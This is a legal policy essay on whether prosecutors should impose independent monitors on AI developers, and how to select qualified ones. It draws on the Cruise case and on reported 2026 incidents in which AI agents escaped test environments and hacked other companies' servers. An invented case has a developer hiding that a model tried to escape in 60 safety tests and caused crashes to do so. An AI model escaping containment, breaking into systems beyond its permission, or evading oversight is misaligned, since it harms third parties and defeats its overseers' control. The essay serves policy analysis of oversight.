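In October 2023 a car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle, which ran over her and stopped. The vehicle did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. The next morning Cruise employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical trouble stopped the part showing the dragging from playing. Cruise sent NHTSA the video later that day, but its written report left out the dragging, as did another report ten days after the crash.

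NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise in September 2024 as part of a consent order, according to Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*. In November, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a criminal settlement, a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024). Cruise had to pay a $500,000 fine, set up a safety compliance program and send prosecutors its own annual progress reports. The announcement mentions no monitor.

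The prosecutors' reasons match several of Monaco's ten factors, which applied at the time. Cruise had investigated itself thoroughly and published the findings, and the employees it held responsible had left. A regulator also oversaw the company. However, Cruise offered to cooperate only after it learned of the government's investigation.

The arrangement's weakness was that it relied on Cruise's own reports, even though Cruise had left the worst fact out of an earlier report to the government. That may have been reasonable once the people responsible had gone, but a prosecutor can't easily tell from an annual report whether the software would now detect a person under the car. NHTSA was better placed to find out. We also know little about how well the self-reporting would have worked, because Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

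### Investigations of AI developers in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. Anthropic has also reported that its agents hacked into other companies' systems. Several authorities are now investigating, but most of them are states:

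- California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and sued it in November. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026).
- Alabama's attorney general is examining whether OpenAI's safety controls broke the state's consumer protection law (Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*).
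- Delaware has served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. The "DOJ" in that headline is Delaware's own Department of Justice.
- Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June, before the Hugging Face incident. He had already widened an earlier investigation to look at possible criminal charges (Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

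Florida's is the only one of these four known to have a criminal side. In September Uthmeier also proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*), which suggests he thought existing state law might not be enough. A state could negotiate outside oversight in a settlement, but the Justice Department's monitor rules do not bind states or foreign prosecutors.

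No federal criminal case against an AI developer seems to be public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*), but it enforces consumer protection law and cannot bring criminal charges itself. The FBI declined to comment on the OpenAI incident in July (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). This is very weak evidence either way, since the FBI often declines to comment whether or not it is investigating.

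One reason may be that the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits these incidents badly. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told its models to attack Hugging Face. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Department's computer crime section, said he would not look to the law as it stands for such a case.

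Others think the law could apply more broadly. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would read like an indictment. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, argued that only the first company this happened to could plead ignorance. Kajunju's point is a good argument that a later company was reckless. But the law seems to require something closer to knowing that a model is inside a particular firm's servers, and a company may not know that even if it knows its models sometimes break out.

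A case like Cruise's would be simpler because it would concern people and documents rather than what a model intended. Prosecutors would have to prove that people at the company deliberately misled the government.

### An invented developer

Suppose an AI developer sends the Commerce Department's AI safety centre the results of 2,000 safety tests on a new model. The company reports that the model tried to escape its test environment in 4 of them, but the real figure is 60. Two managers dropped a batch of bad runs because they didn't want to delay the release.

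Six months later a former engineer tells prosecutors. The company cooperates fully, dismisses the two managers and builds a system that logs every test automatically. By the time the company settles, it has run the system for five months and hired an outside auditor.

The company would probably have avoided a monitor under the 2026 enforcement policy if it had reported the false results before anyone else did. Publishing a blog post about an incident may not be enough, because the policy rewards companies for reporting misconduct to the Department. A post can describe in detail what a model did without admitting that the company's managers lied about it.

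This company did not report itself, so prosecutors have discretion. Assume that the Criminal Division handles the case and applies Galeotti's four considerations.

Misleading the government about AI safety is not among Galeotti's examples of crimes that affect US interests. But the true rate of escape attempts was 3 percent, fifteen times the reported 0.2 percent, and officials might have relied on the false figure when deciding whether agencies could use the model. After this year's hacks, prosecutors would have little trouble explaining why a second false report would be serious. A monitor with access to the raw logs and the testers could make a second false report less likely.

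The lack of other government oversight is the strongest reason for a monitor. Cruise had a regulator that could demand crash reports and had already fined it, but no federal agency supervises AI developers continuously, the way bank examiners supervise a large bank. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposes federal legislation on the subject and that Congress is at an impasse.

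The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the closest thing to a specialist regulator. It appears to lack the power to make a company rebuild its compliance program. Its independence is also in doubt, because its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

The FTC and the states can investigate after something goes wrong, and a court order in California might eventually provide some continuing supervision. Trump has said he is considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. If he gave the board technical staff and legal powers, the case for a monitor would be much weaker.

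**The compliance program and culture.** The company has dismissed the two managers, which counts in its favour. Prosecutors would still need to find out whether the managers acted alone or whether everyone at the company understood that bad results must not delay a release.

**Testing of the new controls.** The logging system has been in place for only five months, and AI developers change their products quickly. If the company releases a new model every three months, the system has covered one or two releases. A control that worked for the last model may miss some of the next model's runs, for example if the new model runs its own tests on computers the system doesn't cover. Prosecutors would have to ask whether the company can keep updating its controls that quickly without outside help.

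As the test is written, this company is a better candidate for a monitor than Cruise was. The main arguments against appointing one are the company's new controls and its auditor.

### What the compliance guidance asks about AI

The Department's guidance for prosecutors, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, has included questions about AI since September 2024. Prosecutors should ask, among other things:

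- how the company assesses what AI could do to its ability to obey criminal law, and whether this is part of its general risk management;
- how it limits unintended consequences, and deliberate or reckless misuse by insiders;
- whether it has controls to check that the AI is trustworthy and reliable, and that people use it only for its intended purposes;
- what standard of human decision-making it measures the AI against, and who is accountable for its use;
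- how quickly it can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with its values.

These questions mainly suit a company that uses AI, such as a bank that screens payments with it. Some also work well for an AI developer. For example, if a model attacks another firm's servers during a test, it is useful to know how quickly the developer noticed and stopped it. The question about intended purposes is harder to apply, since a general-purpose model has thousands of them.

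In the invented case, though, the AI questions could distract prosecutors from the crime. The model's behaviour was worrying, but two managers committed the crime, using a spreadsheet. Prosecutors may learn more from the guidance's older questions about whether the people who check for problems are independent of those who profit from ignoring them, and whether employees can raise concerns without being punished. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face hack. Prosecutors would want evidence of that kind when judging a developer's culture, and they could understand it without knowing anything about machine learning.

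The guidance that Compliance Week reported on 4 December addresses companies that develop advanced AI as well as those that use it, so it may fit developers better.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), calls the agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The order that introduced the term "super intelligence" did not change the legal definition of AI.

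The signatories promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also promised to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether the models work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A committee of each company's board would review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House did not announce any way to enforce it.

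The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement on the new deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce how it will implement its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review whether they are keeping to the accord. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

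### Could the auditor replace a monitor?

Under the 2025 test, prosecutors can treat a company's hiring of an auditor before a settlement as a reason not to impose a monitor. That would include an auditor hired under the accord, even though the promise to hire one is voluntary.

The best argument for relying on the auditor is that a monitor would repeat much of its work. Both would need to read the test logs, interview the testers and run their own tests. If a monitor cost $1 million a month and half of that paid for work the auditor had already done, the company would waste $18 million over three years. Each new team with access to unreleased models also adds people who could leak them or have their accounts stolen. Few people can do this work, so the monitor might hire the auditor's competitors or its former staff.

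The cost argument is weaker than it looks, because Galeotti asks only that costs be proportionate, and $18 million is a small sum for the largest AI developers. The security argument is stronger, though prosecutors could reduce most of the risk by having the monitor work on the company's premises and computers.

The two jobs also differ in ways that matter when a company has lied.

| | Auditor under the accord | Monitor under the 2025 memorandum |
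|---|---|---|
| Who proposes candidates | The company | The company, three to five names |
| Who must approve the choice | No government approval announced | The Criminal Division and the Office of the Deputy Attorney General |
| Main question | Do the models work as their designers intended? | Is the company keeping the settlement's terms? |
| Duty to report to prosecutors | None announced | Set by the settlement |
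| Later work for the company | No restriction announced | None for at least two years |
| If the company refuses to cooperate | No penalty announced | Prosecutors can revive the charges |

A good auditor could have caught the invented company's misreporting. If the auditor had rerun 100 of the tests, the chance of seeing at least one escape attempt would have been about 95 percent at the true rate of 3 percent, but only about 18 percent at the reported rate. Three or more attempts would have been almost impossible to explain at the reported rate. But the auditor would have to choose the tests, run them independently and compare the results with the company's report to the government. An auditor hired only to check the model might find that it tries to escape in 3 percent of tests, tell the company, and never see the report to CAISSI.

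A simpler objection is that all six companies have promised to hire an auditor by the end of the year. If having an auditor were enough to avoid a monitor, none of them could be given one for as long as they kept that promise, whatever they did. The Department has not treated financial auditors as a substitute for monitors. Listed companies in the United States must have outside auditors, and prosecutors still required monitors in 59 of the settlements that Gallo and colleagues studied. The comparison may hold even though financial auditors are not looking for bribes, because AI auditors may not be looking for lies.

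So prosecutors should give the auditor substantial weight only if they can see its contract and results. The settlement could require the auditor to send its findings straight to the Department and bar the company from dismissing it without permission. The auditor would then do much of a monitor's job, though the Department would not have chosen it from a list or checked it for conflicts of interest. Alternatively, prosecutors could appoint a monitor with a small team who relies on the auditor's technical tests and concentrates on whether the company reports them honestly. This would avoid most of the duplicated cost, and it seems the better choice for a company that has already misled the government.

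### What would prosecutors probably do?

The present Department would probably accept the auditor, annual reports and a certification from the company's leaders instead of a monitor, much as prosecutors accepted Cruise's reports. The Fraud Section imposed no monitors in its 12 corporate settlements of 2025, and the White House has praised AI developers for policing themselves. Imposing a monitor on a company that signed the accord would suggest that the accord was not working. The chance of a monitor in the invented case is perhaps one in four.

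A monitor would be more likely if the company had lied twice, if the false report had led to a serious attack, or if the auditor had known about the missing tests and kept quiet. The likelihood would also depend on which office brought the case. A US Attorney's Office acting alone, as in the Cruise case, is not bound by Galeotti's memorandum and could give more weight to Monaco's factors, several of which count against this company. The office would still need agreement from Justice Department officials in Washington.

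## How could the selection rules be adapted to find a qualified monitor for an AI developer?

Prosecutors could make most of the useful changes without a new memorandum. The most important is to list in the settlement the technical skills the monitor's team needs, so that prosecutors can reject candidates who lack them. A few changes need new rules, including a change to the conflict-of-interest certificate. Read literally, the current certificate excludes many people who understand AI but allows a candidate who owns a large amount of a rival's stock.

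### What would the monitor have to judge?

The invented developer reported 4 escape attempts in 2,000 safety tests when the real number was 60. Suppose its monitor finds that the company left 100 runs out of its next report. For each one, the company recorded that the test environment had crashed and the run was therefore invalid. A specialist reads the logs and finds that 70 of the environments crashed before the model had done anything. In the other 30 runs, the model caused the crash while trying to escape, so those runs belong in the report. A lawyer might have accepted all 100 exclusions because each had a documented reason.

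The specialist could still miss the most important fact, which might be that a manager wrote the rule about crashed runs after seeing the results. An investigator could learn this by interviewing the testers.

Technical judgements include whether a test measures what it is supposed to, whether the company tested the same version of the model that it released, and whether anyone could alter the logs. An investigator or lawyer is better than a technical expert at finding out who knew about a problem, whether staff are afraid to report one, and whether the company has kept the settlement's terms. Some questions need both kinds of expertise. For example, to decide whether a safety team can delay a release in practice, the monitor has to know how releases work and how managers put pressure on people.

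| Competence | What the monitor needs it for | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and reading model evaluations | Deciding whether tests are sound and exclusions are justified | An evaluation method that others use, and a practical exercise |
| Training and deployment practice | Finding models or runs that the tests don't cover | Recent work on training or releasing a large model |
| Security | Checking that test environments hold and nobody can alter the logs | Past security tests of large systems, with references |
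| Investigation | Getting documents and honest answers | An inquiry in which the company resisted |
| Compliance | Judging incentives, reporting lines and protection for staff who speak up | A program the candidate ran or reviewed, and how it later performed |
| Law | Interpreting the settlement and handling confidential legal advice | A licence to practise and work on earlier settlements |
| Leadership and plain writing | Settling disagreements and explaining them to prosecutors | A redacted report on a technical subject |

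Nobody is likely to have all seven, so the list is for the team.

The practical exercise may be the most useful evidence. Prosecutors could give each candidate's team one day to find ten mistakes planted in 200 old test logs. The team could use AI tools, as it would on the job, but its members would have to explain their findings in an interview without those tools. The exercise would also test a lawyer's claim that he can always hire good specialists.

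### What do existing standards require?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the closest thing to an official definition of a qualified evaluator. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code is voluntary and was released in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

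Outside evaluators under the code need "significant domain expertise" in the risk they are testing for, and they must be skilled and experienced in evaluating models. They also need proper information security. For evaluation teams in general, the code gives examples of suitable qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience;
- having designed an evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used;
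- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

Prosecutors could copy these requirements almost unchanged. They are specific enough to check, and they don't exclude good engineers without doctorates. But someone could meet all of them without ever having questioned what a company says about itself.

The FTC has used outside assessors for privacy and security for many years. Its 2012 order against Facebook required a "qualified, objective, independent third-party professional" with at least three years of experience in privacy and data protection, and an FTC official had to approve the choice. The assessor found Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, a period in which the company learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. Requiring three years of experience was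 evidently not enough of a safeguard. More recent FTC orders typically bar assessors from relying primarily on what managers tell them, a rule that would also suit the monitor of an AI developer that has already lied to the government.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for AI. It would require auditors to have "deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security, and governance". If one organisation lacks some of this expertise, a lead auditor would hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits of AI developers. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models and could gain from more auditing. However, most of the proposed independence rules come from financial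 auditing and would make the co-authors' own work harder.

Brundage and colleagues also describe four levels of confidence that an audit can provide. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them. They could rule out serious deception only at the top level, which Brundage and colleagues judged infeasible in January 2026. A company that hides a whole set of tests could therefore still fool a technically excellent monitor. The paper's suggestions for finding hidden information include whistleblower channels and rewards, which a former prosecutor would know how to use.

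### The qualifications clause

Galeotti already calls for every settlement with a monitor to contain "a description of the monitor's required qualifications". For the invented developer, it could read:

> The monitor's team shall include at least two people who have designed or led evaluations of general-purpose AI models in the past three years, one person who has tested the security of large computing systems, and one person who has led an investigation of a company. The company shall name these people in its proposal. The monitor may replace them only with the Criminal Division's consent. If any of them disagrees with a finding in the monitor's report, the report shall include the disagreement.

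Without the requirement to name people, a candidate could win the job by promising to hire experts and then hire cheap ones. The last sentence would fix the main weakness of the ZTE arrangement by ensuring that the government hears about disagreements.

A clause can also be too demanding. Suppose 400 people have the evaluation experience, 60 percent of them work for developers, a quarter of the rest have serious conflicts, and half of those left are unavailable. That leaves 60 people, and probably none if the clause also requires experience as a monitor. Prosecutors should be suspicious of very specific requirements suggested by the company, since it may have written them to fit a candidate it prefers.

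### Where could the candidates come from?

Advertising the post would be especially useful, because defence lawyers are unlikely to know many AI evaluators and few evaluators know that monitorships exist. The European code's example of a reasonable search for evaluators is a public call open for 20 business days. That would take all the time a company has to propose monitor candidates, so a shorter call is more practical.

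Universities are a promising source of candidates. Brundage and colleagues point out that many professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students have the technical skills for audits, and suggest training and accrediting them. A professor could work on a monitorship two days a week and would not have to give up an industry career to do so. Academics may know less about how a developer trains and releases its largest models, so they would work best alongside someone with that experience.

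Qualified monitors are harder to find at the moment because the developers that signed the White House accord need many of the same people for their outside audits. A specialist who audits one developer can't easily monitor it too, and a rival will hesitate to show that specialist its unreleased models.

Prosecutors may therefore need to suggest names at the start, not only as a last resort. Morford's rules allow this, so the Standing Committee could approve a departure that lets them suggest two or three specialists. The company would still choose whom to nominate, but it would have to explain why it had not chosen the specialists.

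### Who could assess the candidates?

Prosecutors can judge a candidate's investigations but need help judging their evaluations. The obvious source of help is CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

CAISSI has problems of its own. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director lost the job within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The White House has praised developers for policing themselves, so it might not welcome a demanding monitor,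 and an adviser who reports to it could feel pressure to prefer a lenient one.

In the invented case, CAISSI is also the agency that the company misled. Its staff would know what was wrong with the false report, but they might prefer a monitor who won't ask why they failed to notice it.

It would be better to have two advisers from different institutions, such as one from CAISI and one from a university or national laboratory. Both would sign confidentiality agreements and disclose their ties to developers. They would design the practical exercise and give the committee a written opinion on each candidate's technical ability, but leave the choice to the committee. The prosecutors would keep the opinions with their recommendation memorandum, so that the Office of the Deputy Attorney General could see if the committee had chosen someone whom both advisers thought incompetent.

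Giving an adviser a vote is harder, because Morford called for a committee "of prosecutors". He set only the committee's minimum membership, so a very generous reading would allow an engineer to join as an extra member. It would be safer for the Deputy Attorney General to change the wording.

### Conflicts of interest in a small field

Under Galeotti's certificate, a candidate "holds no interest in" the company and has no relationship with its employees. Consider four candidates to monitor a developer whose shares trade on the stock market:

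- One owns an index fund that includes the company's shares. Read literally, this disqualifies her.
- One used to share an office with a researcher who now works there. This also disqualifies him.
- One has $5 million in shares of the company's closest rival. She can sign the certificate honestly.
- One runs a laboratory that depends on grants from a different rival. He can sign it too.

The last two have much larger conflicts than the first two. The shareholder would profit if a harsh report delayed the company's next model, and she would also see secrets useful to the rival whose shares she owns.

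Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit and disclose any indirect conflicts. Everyone else on the team would have to disclose any shares they hold. They distinguish direct shares from holdings through a fund, but leave the detailed rules for later. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, they would let recent employees of developers work as subcontractors on a specific technical task, but not lead the audit.

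The rule for a monitor should also cover the developer's rivals. The team's leader and senior technical specialist should not directly own shares or options in any leading developer. Other team members should disclose their shares, grants, contracts and job offers from the past three years, and prosecutors should keep each member from working on questions that affect those interests. Morford's "reasonable person" test is enough for friendships and small fund holdings.

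After a crime, recent employees of the company itself are more useful as witnesses than as members of the monitor's team. Someone who left a year ago might have helped design the tests that the monitor is checking, though that may be tolerable in an ordinary audit.

Income is another source of dependence. Brundage and colleagues mention that other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees, though they think this may be too strict for AI. A monitorship would exceed that limit for almost any small evaluation group. A group with $5 million in annual income that earned another $3 million from the monitorship would get 37.5 percent of its income from the company it monitors. The settlement could reduce this dependence by barring the company from dismissing the monitor without prosecutors' consent and requiring it to put each year's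 approved budget in escrow in advance.

The company will also worry about leaks, and the two-year cooling-off period doesn't stop a specialist from going to work for a rival. A ban on working for any developer would drive away most good candidates. It would be better to let each team member see only the secrets they need.

### Fees

Prosecutors can cap hourly rates separately for each role, and they would probably need to. Suppose a specialist earns $1 million a year in salary and shares at a developer, or $500 an hour over 2,000 hours. A firm that matches this pay, and doubles it to cover overheads and unbilled time, has to charge $1,000 an hour. If the settlement caps every role at $800, the firm loses $200 an hour, and the monitored company may get a specialist whom developers wouldn't hire.

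Four specialists who each work 100 hours a month at $1,000 an hour would cost $4.8 million a year, or $14.4 million over three years. The annual cost roughly fits Brundage and colleagues' very uncertain estimate that the most demanding audits would cost several million dollars a year. The three-year total is less than half of the $30 million to $50 million that Gallo and colleagues estimate for an average monitorship. Technical staff therefore need not make a monitorship unusually expensive, especially if they replace some of the junior lawyers.

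The budget also needs to cover computing, because rerunning thousands of tests on a large model costs money on top of the team's hourly fees. The company could provide the computers, but then it might be able to watch the tests and prepare for them, so the team needs an environment that the company can't observe.

### Which changes need new rules?

| Change | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Technical qualifications, a public call, a practical exercise, separate fee caps | Agreement between prosecutors and the company, or prosecutors' own decision |
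| Prosecutors' own nominees from the start, outside advisers to the committee, joint monitors | A departure approved by the Standing Committee |
| A new conflict certificate and technical minimums for every AI case | A new Criminal Division memorandum |
| A vote for a technical specialist, or rules that bind every prosecutor's office | A change by the Deputy Attorney General |

The Standing Committee could probably also approve a different conflict certificate for a single case, since the certificates are part of the selection process. A published rule would be better, because specialists need to know whether they are eligible before they spend weeks on a proposal. For the same reason, a departure from the usual process is a good way to try out prosecutors' nominees or outside advisers once, but not to handle every AI case.

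### Who should lead the team?

**A lawyer with a technical team** is the usual arrangement, and it suits a company whose executives are hostile. But the lawyer may not recognise a serious technical finding, or may soften it because the company's engineers sound convincing. The draft clause above would reduce this risk by requiring the lawyer to report disagreements.

**A technical leader with a lawyer** has the opposite strengths. An evaluator is more likely than a lawyer to ask for the right logs in the first week and to notice when an answer makes no sense. But an evaluator may accept a refusal without challenging it, or mishandle an interview that prosecutors later need as evidence. A good lawyer on the team can prevent many of these mistakes. This design fits the 2025 memorandum as written.

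Appointing two joint monitors, one legal and one technical, would give legal and technical findings equal weight. It would also require two budgets and two sets of meetings, and the company could exploit any disagreement between the monitors. Each monitor might assume that the other has checked whether the logs match the report to the government, so that neither does. Brundage and colleagues warn of a similar loss of accountability when several organisations share an audit. Joint monitors make sense mainly when the settlement covers two separate problems, such as bribery and weak security.

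In the fourth design, a lawyer leads and a government panel does the technical work. The panel's members would not depend on the company for pay, and they could use what they learn in later cases. But if five specialists cost $400,000 a year each, one monitorship would use a fifth of CAISSI's budget. The company couldn't simply pay the bill, because federal agencies generally need permission from Congress to keep outside money. A change in White House policy during the settlement could also disrupt the panel's work. This might become the best design if CAISSI had more money and independence. For now, the government's specialists are more useful as advisers on the choice of monitor.

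For the invented developer, a lawyer or investigator should probably lead the monitoring team, with a senior evaluator as deputy, because the managers' crime was hiding results and the outside auditor could do many of the routine tests. A technical leader would be better if the developer's models had repeatedly broken into other companies' systems, because most of the settlement would then concern whether its containment works. In both cases, the leader's profession matters less than having named specialists who have the right to disagree in the report.

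### Three invented candidates

The following scores are illustrative. Each factor is scored out of 5 and weighted equally. The Department does not publish scores and may not use any.

The former prosecutor has led two monitorships at banks and works for a large law firm. He promises to hire AI specialists but names none. The evaluator runs a group of 12 people and designed a well-known test for escape attempts. She left a rival developer three years ago and still owns shares in it. Her team includes a lawyer with some experience of investigations. The forensic consultant has led one monitorship, and her team includes two academic evaluators, a security tester and a lawyer.

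The amended version scores legal and technical expertise separately, and counts ties to rivals and funders when judging independence.

| Factor | Former prosecutor | Evaluator | Forensic consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| General background, including past monitorships | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Area at issue, if it means false reporting and compliance | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Area at issue, if it means AI testing | 1 | 5 | 4 |
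| Independence from the company | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Independence from the company, rivals and funders | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Resources | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Cost | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Anything else, such as fit with the business | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **2025 total, legal reading of "area"** | **26** | **20** | **23** |
| **2025 total, technical reading of "area"** | **22** | **22** | **23** |
| **Amended total** | **27** | **23** | **27** |

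Under the 2025 factors, the former prosecutor wins easily if prosecutors read "area" in a legal sense, and the consultant wins narrowly if they read it in a technical sense.

Scoring legal and technical expertise separately produces only a tie, because the former prosecutor's other strengths make up for knowing almost nothing about AI. A minimum score breaks the tie. If every team needs at least 3 each for legal expertise, technical expertise and independence, only the consultant qualifies, because the former prosecutor fails on technical expertise and the evaluator fails on independence.

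The other two candidates could try again. The evaluator could sell her shares, but people who leave a private company often can't sell quickly. The former prosecutor could add two good evaluators and a security tester to his team. If that raised his technical score to 4 and lowered his cost score to 2, he would have 29 points and win. Under the amended rules, the monitor would then be another former prosecutor, but one with a team that could read the logs.

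### Are specialists too close to the industry?

Many of the people who can evaluate the most capable models have worked for a developer or taken money from one, or hope to. They may also have friends there, or share its managers' belief that a small delay would only help a less careful competitor. A former prosecutor usually has none of these ties, which is a good reason to include one on the monitor's team.

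Ties to the industry are a fairly weak reason to keep specialists off a monitor's team. A monitor with no technical staff has to get explanations from the company's own engineers, who are closer to the industry than any outside specialist. Former prosecutors can also have ties to the company's defence lawyers.

Other specialists can also check technical work with fairly little effort. Suppose the monitor's evaluator wrongly approves all 100 of the excluded runs, including the 30 in which the model caused the crash. If someone from another institution rereads 20 of the 100 at random, the chance of missing all 30 is less than one in a thousand. It is much harder to repeat a lawyer's interviews and discover that the questions were too gentle. But rereading the logs won't reveal tests that the evaluator never asked to see, so the investigators need to ask the company's staff what else exists.

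The prospect of future jobs is the hardest part of the problem. The cooling-off period covers only the monitored company, but a specialist who writes a severe report may worry that it will discourage the other developers, which are few and pay very well, from hiring them. Prosecutors can't remove that worry, but they can insist that at least one senior technical member of the team has a secure career outside the industry, such as a tenured professorship.
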